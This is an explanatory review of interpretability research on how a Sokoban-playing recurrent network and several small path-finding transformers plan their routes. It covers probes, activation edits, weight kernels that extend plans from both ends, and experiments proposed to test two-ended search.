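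The researchers designed two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In the first, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the second, three boxes are already next to their targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the "never" weights all along the short route at every step. They also added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent, or the box, had gone that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route.

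They tried this with five separately trained probes on 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. As a control, they repeated the edits with five random probes scaled to a similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across the probes.

| Edited layer | Agent's route: trained | Agent's route: random | Box's route: trained | Box's route: random |
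|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random probes' results are less reassuring than their averages suggest. For the agent's route at layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8% with a spread of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five probes succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. This is probably because the levels offer only two routes, so an edit that merely spoils the short one may send the agent down the long one. The trained probes succeeded far more consistently. For boxes at layer 3, they succeeded 80.6% of the time, against 4.1% for the random probes, a difference that is hard to attribute to general disruption.

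The edits changed the agent's plan as well as its moves. After four moves of an edited level, the probes typically decoded the long route, including squares that the researchers had not edited. The agent then followed this altered plan to the end of the level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* likewise found that the plan represented in its separately trained DRC controls the network's moves. The success rates may understate this control because, as Taufeeque and colleagues later argued, probes mix the channels that drive behaviour with others that are only correlated with it.

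A partial version of the edit hints at the direction in which the network extends its plans. When Bush and colleagues added only the arrows on the long route and no "never" weights on the short one, success fell sharply for the agent's path but much less for the boxes' routes. In the box levels, an arrow at the box's starting square can apparently be enough for the network to draw the rest of the route from there, as forward extension would. The researchers varied the number of arrows from none to three, always at the beginning of the long route. A matching test of backward extension would place a single arrow beside the target and check whether the plan extends back from it.

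One edit did imitate the result of a backward search. The researchers built 200 more corridor levels like those above, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. They then added a single arrow at the entrance to represent the agent walking into the corridor, as if its path had already grown back from the far end. At layer 2, this edit often made the agent push the nearby box aside and solve the level, still without thinking steps. An arrow on the box itself, pointing out of the way, worked no better than a random vector at layer 2 but much better at layer 3. The researchers infer that the network detects conflicts between the two plans at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 then updates the box's route. The agent can therefore use the kind of plan a backward search would produce, whether or not it usually searches backward.

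### During training and in other networks

The plans appear early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a version of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each version. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each version could solve only with five thinking steps. Versions with more readable plans gained more from the extra time, and so did versions whose plans improved more over the 15 ticks. This fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan, but it is weaker evidence than the edits, because nearly everything about a network improves early in training and any two such measures would tend to rise together.

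The same methods gave similar results on DRCs of other shapes. After 100 million training steps, a network with one layer that ran nine times per move solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and a network with nine layers that ran once per move solved 94.2%. The main agent solved 97.3% after 250 million steps. The nine-layer network represented box routes reliably only in layers 6 to 8. Edits to those routes worked best at layer 6, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Evidently, a layer can hold an accurate copy of a plan after the network has finished selecting it.

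Bush and colleagues also trained a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory. Each block runs once, so a plan can develop only from one block to the next. The probes for box routes improved until about block 10 and those for the agent's path until about block 16, which again suggests that boxes come first. They show four of its plans developing, two of which were correct by block 10. One of these appears to grow forward from the boxes on the lower left and backward from the targets on the upper right. One level is very little evidence, but if the pattern is common, bidirectional planning doesn't require recurrence.

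In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it, and power pills briefly let it eat the ghosts. By contrast with the Sokoban agent, a DRC(3,3) trained on this game showed little sign of representing agent approach direction as originally defined, over the rest of the episode. The 1×1 probes could decode whether the agent would enter a square within the next 16 steps. When the probes also had to decode the direction of entry, the larger ones did much better than the smaller ones, so information about direction may be spread over neighbouring positions.

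The decoded paths often led from the agent to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. In a conference talk, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon. Mini PacMan has no fixed set of final squares to work back from, so this difference from the Sokoban agent is to be expected if the training task determines the direction of search. The results are preliminary and include no edits to the agent's activations.

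### How to measure growth from both ends

Bush and colleagues have good evidence that the plans are present and that behaviour depends on them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) matches the first claim to probes and the second to interventions. For the direction in which plans grow, Bush and colleagues offer only examples, which they call qualitative. They don't report how many levels they looked at, or what share of routes grew from the box, from the target or from both. The checklist in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* has the same gap. It requires probes to beat a baseline by a substantial margin, but for two-ended growth it requires only that both kinds of extension occur.

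Even typical pictures could look like a bidirectional search when the network isn't doing one. An arrow appears on a square once the probe's score for some direction exceeds its score for "never". The ends of a route are easier to predict than the middle, because every box that still has to move will leave its starting square and every empty target will receive a box from one of its neighbours, while there may be several ways round in between. If a network gradually became more certain of the whole route at once, arrows would appear first near the boxes and targets and last in the middle, as they would in a search from both ends. This explanation works less well for the corridor levels, where there is only one way through, but those show growth from a single end.

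A better test would time the arrows over several thousand unseen levels. The researchers could hold the agent still for five steps, as before, and read all three layers after every tick. For each box, they would take the squares of the route along which the agent finally pushed it. They would then record the first tick at which the probe decodes the correct direction at each square and continues to do so. On a route of nine squares, with growth of one square per tick, the possible methods predict these times:

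| Growth | Square 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (next to target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| From the target | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| From both ends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Everywhere at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Real growth may be faster or slower, and may differ between the two ends. If a square lies a steps along the route from the box and b steps from the square next to the target, a two-ended search predicts that its arrow appears at about

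$$T = T_0 + \min\left(\frac{a}{v_F},\; \frac{b}{v_B}\right),$$

where $v_F$ and $v_B$ are the forward and backward speeds in squares per tick and $T_0$ is the time before growth begins. A search from the box alone has $T = T_0 + a/v_F$, and one from the target alone has $T = T_0 + b/v_B$. Fitting all three formulas to half of the levels and comparing their errors on the other half would show which describes the network best. A simpler count would also help: the share of routes on which a piece attached to the box and a piece attached to the target both exist, with a gap between them, before they join.

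To deal with the threshold problem, the researchers could set a separate threshold for each distance from a box or target so that the probe draws false arrows equally often at every distance. That would remove the advantage the ends get from being easier to guess, but the network might still settle them first for some other reason.

Removing one end of the route would address that possibility. The levels with three boxes already beside their targets suit this test because the fourth box has only one target left. If the researchers erase that target, a two-ended search should still draw the first few squares out from the box, on the same ticks as before, and nothing should grow back from where the target was. If they erase the box instead, a two-ended search should draw only the piece attached to the target, while a search from the box alone would draw nothing. The network never saw such boards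 in training, so the test also needs a control in which the researchers erase one of the other boxes or targets and check that the fourth box's route still grows normally.

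## Tracing both searches in a Sokoban network's weights

In a convolutional network, the weights determine which squares can influence which. Paths can grow forward if an arrow on one square strengthens the arrow on the next square of a route, and backward if it strengthens the arrow on the previous square. The weights stay fixed during play, so researchers can look for these connections without observing a path as it grows. Taufeeque and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found both kinds of connection in their DRC.

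### Channels that store paths

The network's hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and found 59 that store plans. Twenty of these represent box pushes in a single direction, ten represent the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square is active if the agent will later push a box right from that square. The other 37 channels mark features such as targets, pass on the agent's next move, or have no known meaning.

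The labels are approximate. In many channels, the pattern appears a square or two from its true position, and some channels signal with negative values instead of positive ones. To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves. For the box channels, the predictions correlated 66% with the real activity on average. Without the future moves, the average correlation was 21%.

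Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network can therefore plan two different pushes from the same square, one soon and one later. After the agent makes the first push, the plan for the second shifts from the long-term channel to the short-term one. Bush and colleagues' probes could not have shown this, because the probes predicted only the next push at each square.

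To test how much the network relies on these channels, the researchers cleared the information a group of them had carried over from earlier moves, then measured the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels.

| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels cleared. Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the same number of other channels. The network still solved some levels with all 59 path channels cleared, presumably because it can rebuild a short plan from the board within a single move.

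The researchers also edited path channels to represent a different move, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly in 88.1% of cases.

### How a path starts and grows

On each tick, a ConvLSTM layer computes its new hidden state h as

$$h = o \odot \tanh\big(f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j\big),$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the cell state from the previous tick, i, j, f and o are grids of numbers called gates, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each gate is a sum of convolutions over the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, passed through a squashing function.

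Taufeeque and colleagues simplified this by replacing each part with its average value. Doing so to the cell state at the start of every move lowered performance by 21%, and doing so to the forget gate f lowered it by 3%. When they did it to the hidden state or to any of the other three gates, the network solved no levels at all. Most of the plan therefore passes from tick to tick through the hidden state, and the kernels that read the hidden state are the place to look for path growth. (Bush and colleagues probed the cell state, but in this network the two states look much alike.)

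The encoder produces the first path segments. Because it is linear, the researchers could multiply its kernels with those of a gate to get one 9×9 kernel that shows what each channel responds to on the board. In a typical box channel, a box activates squares ahead of it in the channel's direction, and a target activates the squares that lead up to it. A "box right" channel starts with short segments to the right of boxes and to the left of targets. There are exceptions, including one "box right" channel in which the encoder starts segments only at the box and the agent.

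Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments. Linear kernels continue a path in the same direction, with separate versions for forward and backward growth. Turn kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, and the same turn kernel serves both forward and backward growth. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a path tends to go straight until something stops it.

On their own, the linear kernels would also extend paths past the ends of a route, into the target's square or back through the box. The encoder and the channels that mark targets counteract this with negative contributions at those squares. Similar contributions keep paths out of walls.

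The network works out the boxes' routes first and then the agent's, which supports what Bush and colleagues suspected. For example, one kernel copies the "box down" pattern into an "agent down" channel and shifts it up a square, to where the agent has to stand to push the box. The agent channels also have their own forward and backward extension kernels, which build a route from the agent to the box. Other channels extract the next step from this route and spread it over the whole board for the output network to use.

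On a 20×20 level, path activity extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four moves. Four moves take 12 ticks, so each end grew by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 squares per tick, even with the encoder's head start. The three convolutions in each tick could in principle extend a path by three squares. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that having path channels in all three layers should help a path grow by more than one square per tick, but the paths on this level grew much more slowly.

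### Two segments joining on a small board

This simplified example uses invented numbers to show how the two searches meet. In the level below, P is the agent, the box is on square a, and T is the target.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  .  .  #
#  P  a  b  c  d  #
#  #  #  #  #  e  #
#  #  #  #  #  T  #
#  #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The box has to go right to d and then down to T. A complete plan therefore has right arrows on a, b and c and down arrows on d and e. (After pushing the box to d, the agent walks around through the two open squares at the top and pushes it down.)

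Suppose the encoder creates an arrow of strength 1 at each end, on a and e. Each round, new arrows can appear next to existing ones. A new arrow's strength is 0.8 times that of a neighbouring arrow in line with it, plus 0.4 times that of one around a corner, minus 1 if there is a wall where the box would go or where the agent would have to stand. The arrow appears only if the total is positive.

| Round | a (right) | b (right) | c (right) | d (down) | e (down) |
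|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1 |

In round 1, each end grows by one square. In round 2, the arrow on c receives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from b and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from d. The two segments now meet at c, where the arrow is stronger than on the neighbouring squares because it receives input from both sides.

In round 3, the arrow on c also produces a competing upward push on d, with a strength of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38. The down arrow already on d wins because its strength is 0.8.

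If paths grow only from the box, the arrow on c has a strength of 0.64 in round 2. In round 3 it produces an upward and a downward arrow on d, both with a strength of 0.26, so nothing yet favours the correct turn. The route reaches e only in round 4, with its strength down to 0.20. In this example, growing paths from both ends halves the number of rounds, keeps the signal strong and determines which way to turn.

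### Erasing a failed path

When a path runs into a dead end, the wall puts a negative value in the path channel at that point. The backward kernels, which normally grow paths back from targets, then carry the negative value back along the path one square at a time, erasing it from its far end. If a path growing back from a target fails, the forward kernels erase it in the same way, in the opposite direction.

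Unlike dead-end filling, this erases only paths the network has already proposed. The extension kernels do the erasing, so the network needs no separate mechanism for backtracking.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows an example in which a planned path leads into a wall. Over four moves, the negative values spread back along the path. When the researchers removed them, the agent ignored the wall.

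The paper tests the same idea on many cases by changing a negative value next to a planned square to a positive one. If backtracking works as the paper describes, the square should then keep its activation. It did in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would leave a box stuck, so many of the test cases may not have involved backtracking. The researchers expect that excluding those cases would raise the figure, but they did not exclude them. The evidence for this kind of backtracking is therefore strong only in the long-term channels.

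### Choosing one route

Several paths can grow from the same box, but the agent can follow only one, so the network selects one through a winner-takes-all mechanism. Kernels between short-term channels for different directions have negative weights, so a strong "down" activation at a square weakens "right" at the same square, and vice versa. Once one direction has a small lead, the difference grows until the other disappears. Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can store a later push while it is still selecting an earlier one.

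To test this, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going right and then down, the other down and then right. Both were about equally active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network never settled on one.

The winner-takes-all mechanism works somewhat like the first-contact rule. As soon as a path connects a box to a target, its activation rises and suppresses the alternatives, even if one of them would have been shorter.

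### Training history and other networks

The researchers followed the winner-takes-all weights through training. For each saved version of the network, they averaged the weights from each direction's channels to themselves ("self") and to the channels for other directions ("cross"), then computed

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}.$$

The result is +1 if channels strengthen their own direction and suppress the others, and −1 if they do the opposite. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million training steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the 2 billion total.

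The change looks more abrupt than it was, because the formula jumps to exactly +1 as soon as self is positive and cross is negative, however small the two averages are. The weights kept growing long after that, to about 0.5 for self and 0.2 for cross. The timing still fits the finding in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that most of the benefit from extra thinking time developed within the first 70 million steps, by which point the winner-takes-all pattern was already in place.

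The researchers trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights and found the same structure. Labelling hundreds of channels by hand would have taken too long, so they wrote a program that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves. With it they found between 28 and 36 channels for single directions in each new network, compared with 38 in the original. Every network had both long-term and short-term direction channels. Each network's kernels, averaged over the box channels, had a forward and a backward extension pattern, and most also had the winner-takes-all pattern.

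This makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. But all five networks have the same architecture and learned the same game, so they can't show whether a different kind of network would learn the same mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues name transformers and other recurrent networks as possible exceptions.

### Why weights are better evidence of direction

The main difficulty with probes was that arrows might appear first near boxes and targets only because those squares are easier to predict. Examining the weights largely avoids this problem, because a backward kernel raises activity on the square before an active one regardless of the level's layout or the threshold a researcher sets for drawing an arrow.

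A backward kernel alone would be ambiguous evidence of backward search, because the network also uses it to erase failed forward paths. The kernel could also serve only to keep neighbouring arrows consistent in a plan that the network had found some other way. These alternatives are less likely because the encoder starts segments at the targets, pointing towards them, before any path from a box could have arrived. The backward kernels can then extend these segments.

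Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also pick up channels the network does not act on, and their group's earlier results support this. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports F1 scores of 86% for a probe for the boxes' directions and 72% for one for the agent's directions. But edits based on the box probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases, and edits based on the agent probe did so in only 7%.

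Part of the shortfall came from edits that would have left a box stuck, which the agent tended to resist. The researchers therefore also tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any worked, which raised the figures to 82.5% and 20.7%. In the weights, the agent channels copy much of their content from the box channels, so edits to the agent's plan may not last, which could explain why they had so little effect.

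In the 2024 paper, which used only probes, the group concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing several plans and choosing the one with the highest value, partly because a probe they had trained to read a plan's value had failed. According to the later paper on the network's weights, the strength of a path's activation serves as its value, so there may be no separate number for the probe to find.

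*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* adds a small piece of evidence that the direction of planning is harder to see than the plan itself. Its AI research agents received a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their results. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 main findings. They usually found suitable facts to probe for, but missed the finding that the network plans in both directions. This doesn't show that probes caused the failure, because the agents also had the network's weights and could have studied them.

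One weakness of the weight evidence is that the clean forward and backward patterns are averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels between "box down" channels, many had the expected pattern but most did not. The individual kernels may still add up to the average behaviour, since several channels represent the same direction and their outputs combine through the gates. But an average is weaker evidence of what a network does than a pattern that every kernel shares.

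### How closely the network matches a textbook search

Taufeeque and colleagues divide a search algorithm into four parts: a way to represent states, a model of the moves between them, a rule for choosing what to expand, and a value for choosing among finished plans. They find a counterpart for each in the network. The table adds two parts that matter in bidirectional search.

| Textbook search | Counterpart in the network | Main difference |
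|---|---|---|
| State | Path activity at each square | No entry represents a whole arrangement of boxes |
| Transition model | Extension kernels and negative signals at obstacles | Extends one box's path by a square instead of producing a new board |
| Expansion rule | Straight extension is stronger than turning | All path ends grow at once |
| Value | Strength of activation, compared by winner-takes-all | Compares directions at a square, not whole solutions |
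| Frontier | Squares where path segments currently end | The network keeps no list of them |
| g-value | None | Activation does not measure path length |

The transition model is the closest match. The kernels encode the Sokoban rule that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push, and the network learned this through model-free training.

The match is weakest for states. The DRC plans a path for each box on the same set of channels, so when two segments join, they form a route for one box, whereas a textbook search would produce a solution to the entire level. The extension kernels alone also would not stop two boxes' paths from ending at the same target, which Bush and colleagues saw happen in an early plan.

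Without g-values, the network appears to have neither number that the classical stopping rules compare. Paths grow at a limited speed, so a shorter path usually connects first and wins, but the researchers built a case in which a longer path beat a shorter one.

Taufeeque and colleagues write in their slides that they can identify "sort of a value function", which seems about right. Activation determines which path survives, and evidence against a path lowers its activation. But path activation leaves out the training reward's penalty for every step. The researchers also call the network a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that itself optimises for a goal, which may differ from the goal of its training. Whether the label fits depends on how much a system must compare plans to qualify. Under the group's 2024 definition, a search has to generate several plans, evaluate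 their predicted outcomes and select the best. The network generates competing paths and selects between them, though its evaluation is local and rough.

### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network. The path channels show where each box will go, but the researchers can't explain what determines which box the agent pushes next. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another, and returns to the first, which saves walking.

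Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle's shape, also sometimes make the network choose another route. These switches don't track the best solution. In Bush and colleagues' network, by contrast, routes still formed with no agent on the board. The two findings are compatible if the network doesn't need the agent's position to form a plan, but the position can affect which of two similar plans it chooses. The position could have this effect through the encoder kernels, which start segments at the agent as well as at boxes.

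### Disabling one direction at a time

The paper does not report the most direct test of two-ended search, which is to disable only the forward kernels or only the backward ones. The researchers did disable connections between directions and remove negative values. The missing experiment should be feasible because they identified the forward and backward kernels separately. Within each kernel that connects a direction's channels to each other, they would set to zero only the weights that bring activity from the square behind, or only those that bring it from the square ahead.

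The solve rate alone would be hard to interpret, because without backward kernels the network could also no longer erase failed forward paths. It might then fail more levels even if it never searched backward from a target. Turns cause a similar problem, because forward and backward growth share the same turn kernels. A straight corridor with one box, one target and no side branches avoids both problems.

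A standard board is too small for this. Its longest corridor has eight squares, and the encoder, which sees four squares in each direction, might fill most of that from the two ends before the extension kernels did anything. The group has already run the recurrent layers on larger boards, so a corridor of about 14 squares should work. The researchers could then read the path channels after every tick while holding the agent still. The possible results are easy to tell apart:

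| Kernels disabled | If both ends normally grow | If mainly the box end grows | If mainly the target end grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Path completes from the target, but later | Path stays incomplete | Little change |
| Backward | Path completes from the box, but later | Little change | Path stays incomplete |

If the two ends grow at the same speed, a path growing from only one end should take about twice as many ticks to cover the whole distance. It may also fade before it arrives, as it did in the example above. Repeating the test on corridors of several lengths would distinguish a path that fades from one that never grew in that direction, since a fading path should still complete the shorter corridors.

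As a control, the researchers could remove the same number of similarly sized weights from the same kernels, chosen without regard to direction. They could also repeat the experiment on the four additional networks, since a consistent result across several networks would be stronger evidence than a result from one. If the averaged kernel patterns accurately describe what these networks do, disabling either direction should leave half of the plan growing much as before.

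## Small transformers trained to find paths

The evidence for two-ended search in the Sokoban networks comes from one architecture, in which each convolution moves information by only one square. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, do not have this limit. Researchers have analyzed several small transformers trained to find paths. Some search backward from the goal, and others join path segments across the graph at once. None of these studies shows one search from the start meeting another from the goal, except where the training data prescribed it.

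A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which here are mostly labels for the vertices (points) of a graph. It keeps a list of numbers for each position and updates these numbers layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads compare positions and copy information between those that match, however far apart they are. The input describes the graph as a list of edges, and two edges that share a vertex can be anywhere in that list.

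### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees of 16 vertices, each with at most two children. The input listed the edges, followed by the goal (always a leaf) and the root. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal, one vertex at a time. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

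The network searches backward from the goal, although it outputs the path forward. The first layer copies each edge's parent to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its answer. Each later layer finds the edge leading to the most recently reached vertex and adds that edge's parent. If the path is R, a, b, c, G, the second layer adds c, the third adds b and the fourth adds a, which is the correct step after R. Six layers can climb at most five edges this way.

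To test this account, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree. If the third layer writes only the vertex two edges above the goal, the swap should not reduce performance when both trees have the same vertex there. The network kept nearly all of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

Classical theory would have predicted the direction. Each vertex in a tree has only one parent, so a backward search has only one option at each step, while a forward search may have two children to choose between. Setting $b_B = 1$ in the formula for the best meeting point gives $p = 0$, which means that the backward search should cover the whole path.

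On longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices at the same time. It stores the resulting pieces in "register tokens", positions such as commas whose original content isn't needed for the task. If the last position holds the path from B to G and a register token holds the path from A to B, the network can copy the second piece to the last position and move up several edges at once. A probe recovered these pieces from the register tokens with an F1 score of 93%. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a large effect beyond that.

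Both pieces in such a merge grew upward, so the merge isn't a forward search meeting a backward one. The input order is further evidence, because the edge list comes before the goal and a position in this type of transformer can read only earlier positions. Pieces stored within the edge list therefore can't depend on which leaf is the goal.

An observer could still mistake the process for bidirectional search. If a register token's piece happens to include the root, the network briefly holds one piece attached to each end of the path, with a gap between them. Counting such cases would give a false positive here, although it seemed a reasonable simple test for Sokoban routes.

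When merging isn't enough, the last two layers use a heuristic that favours the current vertex's non-leaf children. The analysis covers only inputs that list edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists. Brinkmann and colleagues' preliminary observations suggest that other edge orders change little except which tokens serve as registers.

### Writing the path backward, then forward

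A one-layer transformer can't climb several edges internally, but it can write down each step and read it back. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied two versions of the tree task in which the network writes out its steps this way. In "backward reasoning", the network writes the path from the goal to the root. In "forward reasoning", it writes that path and then writes it in reverse, from the root to the goal.

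Backward reasoning needs one attention head, which compares the current vertex with the child of every edge and outputs the parent from the matching edge. Forward reasoning needs two heads. One picks the next vertex, while the other tracks the stage and switches it when the path reaches the root. The first head then looks up the edges the network has already written and outputs them in reverse. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting with all trained weights at zero, finds both solutions and that they work on unseen trees.

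Despite its name, forward reasoning contains no forward search, because its second stage only reverses a path that the network has already found. A forward search of a maze similarly has to trace its route back after reaching the goal. The results also don't show which direction a network would search if it weren't shown one, because the training examples spelled out both stages in order.

### Graphs that block shortcuts

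Backward search is unusually easy in a tree because each vertex has at most one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) instead used directed acyclic graphs, whose edges are one-way and never form a loop. A vertex can have several parents as well as several children, so a search may have to choose between edges whether it runs forward or backward. Given a start and a goal, the network outputs only the next vertex on a path between them.

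A network can do well on this task without searching if the training graphs are too easy. In randomly generated graphs, the network rarely has to look more than one or two steps ahead to find the right branch, and almost never more than six. A network trained on such graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead.

The researchers therefore designed a "balanced" set of graphs. To make a graph with lookahead L, they start with a chain of L edges from the start to the goal. They add other chains from the start, each with L or L + 1 edges, so that the correct branch doesn't stand out by its length. Another chain leads into the start, which would otherwise be the only vertex with no parent. They then attach more vertices, with up to three parents and three children each, and shuffle all the labels. Every lookahead is equally common in the training data.

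A six-layer network trained on these graphs, which had up to 41 vertices, was almost perfect on balanced, random and star-shaped test graphs. Another network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, also worked on lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not on larger ones.

### Reconstructing the computation

To find out how these networks search, Saparov and colleagues worked backward from the answer on one input at a time:

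1. They run the network and record its activations, attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, they change each attention weight that feeds the answer, either to zero or to a large value. If the score of the predicted vertex drops enough, they mark the weight as important.
3. They do the same in the earlier layers, marking a weight if changing it affects either the prediction or an important weight in the last layer.
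4. For each important weight, they work out what information made the two positions match. They replace one vertex label with an unused one, or erase the marker for one position, and see whether the match changes.
5. Starting from the first layer, they keep a copying operation only if earlier operations had already delivered the information it depends on. They then discard any operation that doesn't lead to the answer.

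The result is a diagram showing, layer by layer, which vertex's position copied information from which. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need a list of facts to look for, although the researchers had a hypothesis when they sorted the operations into types.

The researchers hypothesized that the networks search by path merging. Each vertex's position stores a set of vertices connected to it by known paths, and each layer combines that set with the set stored at a vertex on its boundary. The researchers counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges linked every vertex on the solution path to the answer. They checked 2,000 inputs, and path merging explained almost all of those that the trained networks had learned to handle. It did not appear in an untrained network.

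The method does not rule out other mechanisms, because it discards operations that fit neither merging nor direct copying from vertices reachable from the start or the goal. Saparov and colleagues accept that the networks may also use heuristics on some inputs.

### Eight steps in four layers

Suppose the vertices on an eight-step path are numbered from 0 (the start) to 8 (the goal), and each position stores the set of vertices that lead to its own vertex. These sets can then grow as follows.

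| Layer | Each vertex copies from | Stored at 4 | Stored at 6 | Stored at 8 (goal) | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step back | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 step back | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 steps back | 0–3 | 2–5 | 4–7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 steps back | 0–3 | 0–5 | 0–7 | 8 |

In layer 3, for example, the goal's set contains 6 and 7. Vertex 6 has already collected 4 and 5, so copying from it extends the goal's set back to 4. In layer 4, the goal copies from vertex 4, whose set goes back to the start. The network can then choose vertex 1, the neighbour of the start that appears in the goal's set.

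The trained networks don't always merge this efficiently. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and many merges were not maximal. Six layers of perfect doubling would reach 32 steps, further than any training example required, so training didn't require the network to double every time. This also explains why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed on lookaheads not far above 12.

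### Which way do the merges run?

In an appendix, Saparov and colleagues ask whether their networks search forward or backward. They took 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and counted the merges between vertices on the solution path.

The network trained on lookaheads of up to 20 followed the pattern in the table above. Vertices copied mostly from one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third, and four steps back in the fourth. Saparov and colleagues interpret this as searching backward from the goal. In the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12, layers 1 and 4 copied mostly from earlier vertices on the path, but layers 2 and 3 copied mostly from later ones.

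They conclude that the direction may depend on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights, and that more experiments are needed. The two networks also had different training data, so comparing them can't show whether the seed or the data determined the direction. Training a dozen networks on the same balanced graphs, with only the seed changed, would test the effect of the seed separately. By contrast, all five of Taufeeque and colleagues' DRCs had both forward and backward extension kernels.

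"Direction" also has a weaker meaning in path merging than in search. The network can store a segment from vertex 4 to vertex 8 at either end. Copying from earlier vertices gives vertex 8 a list of vertices that lead to it, while copying from later vertices gives vertex 4 a list of vertices reachable from it. The segment is the same in both cases, and it doesn't have to start growing from the start or the goal. The network with mixed directions would therefore pass a test that checked only for both forward and backward extension, even though it isn't running a search from each end.

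### A meeting in the middle without two searches

Just before the last merge in the eight-step example, vertex 4's set reaches back to the start and the goal's set reaches back to vertex 4. Layer 4 then joins them at the midpoint. Someone who looked only at these two positions would see the pattern expected from a bidirectional search.

On a path this short, the number of layers doesn't distinguish path merging from a two-ended search that extends each end by one edge per layer, because both need four layers. On a 64-step path, path merging would need 7 layers and the two-ended search would need 32.

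The early layers' computation at the middle of the path is more informative. After two rounds of a two-ended search, only vertices within two steps of an end belong to a partial path, so vertex 4 holds nothing beyond its own edges. In path merging, vertex 4's set already contains 2 and 3 by then. This comparison must exclude the first layer, because a network that searches from one end may also use that layer to read in all the edges, as Brinkmann and colleagues' network does.

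Saparov and colleagues counted such merges in the middle of the path, which is good evidence against a two-ended search in the network trained on lookaheads of up to 20. The evidence that merging happens at every vertex is weaker, because their reconstruction drops operations that don't contribute to the answer and so would miss most merges on branches that don't reach the goal.

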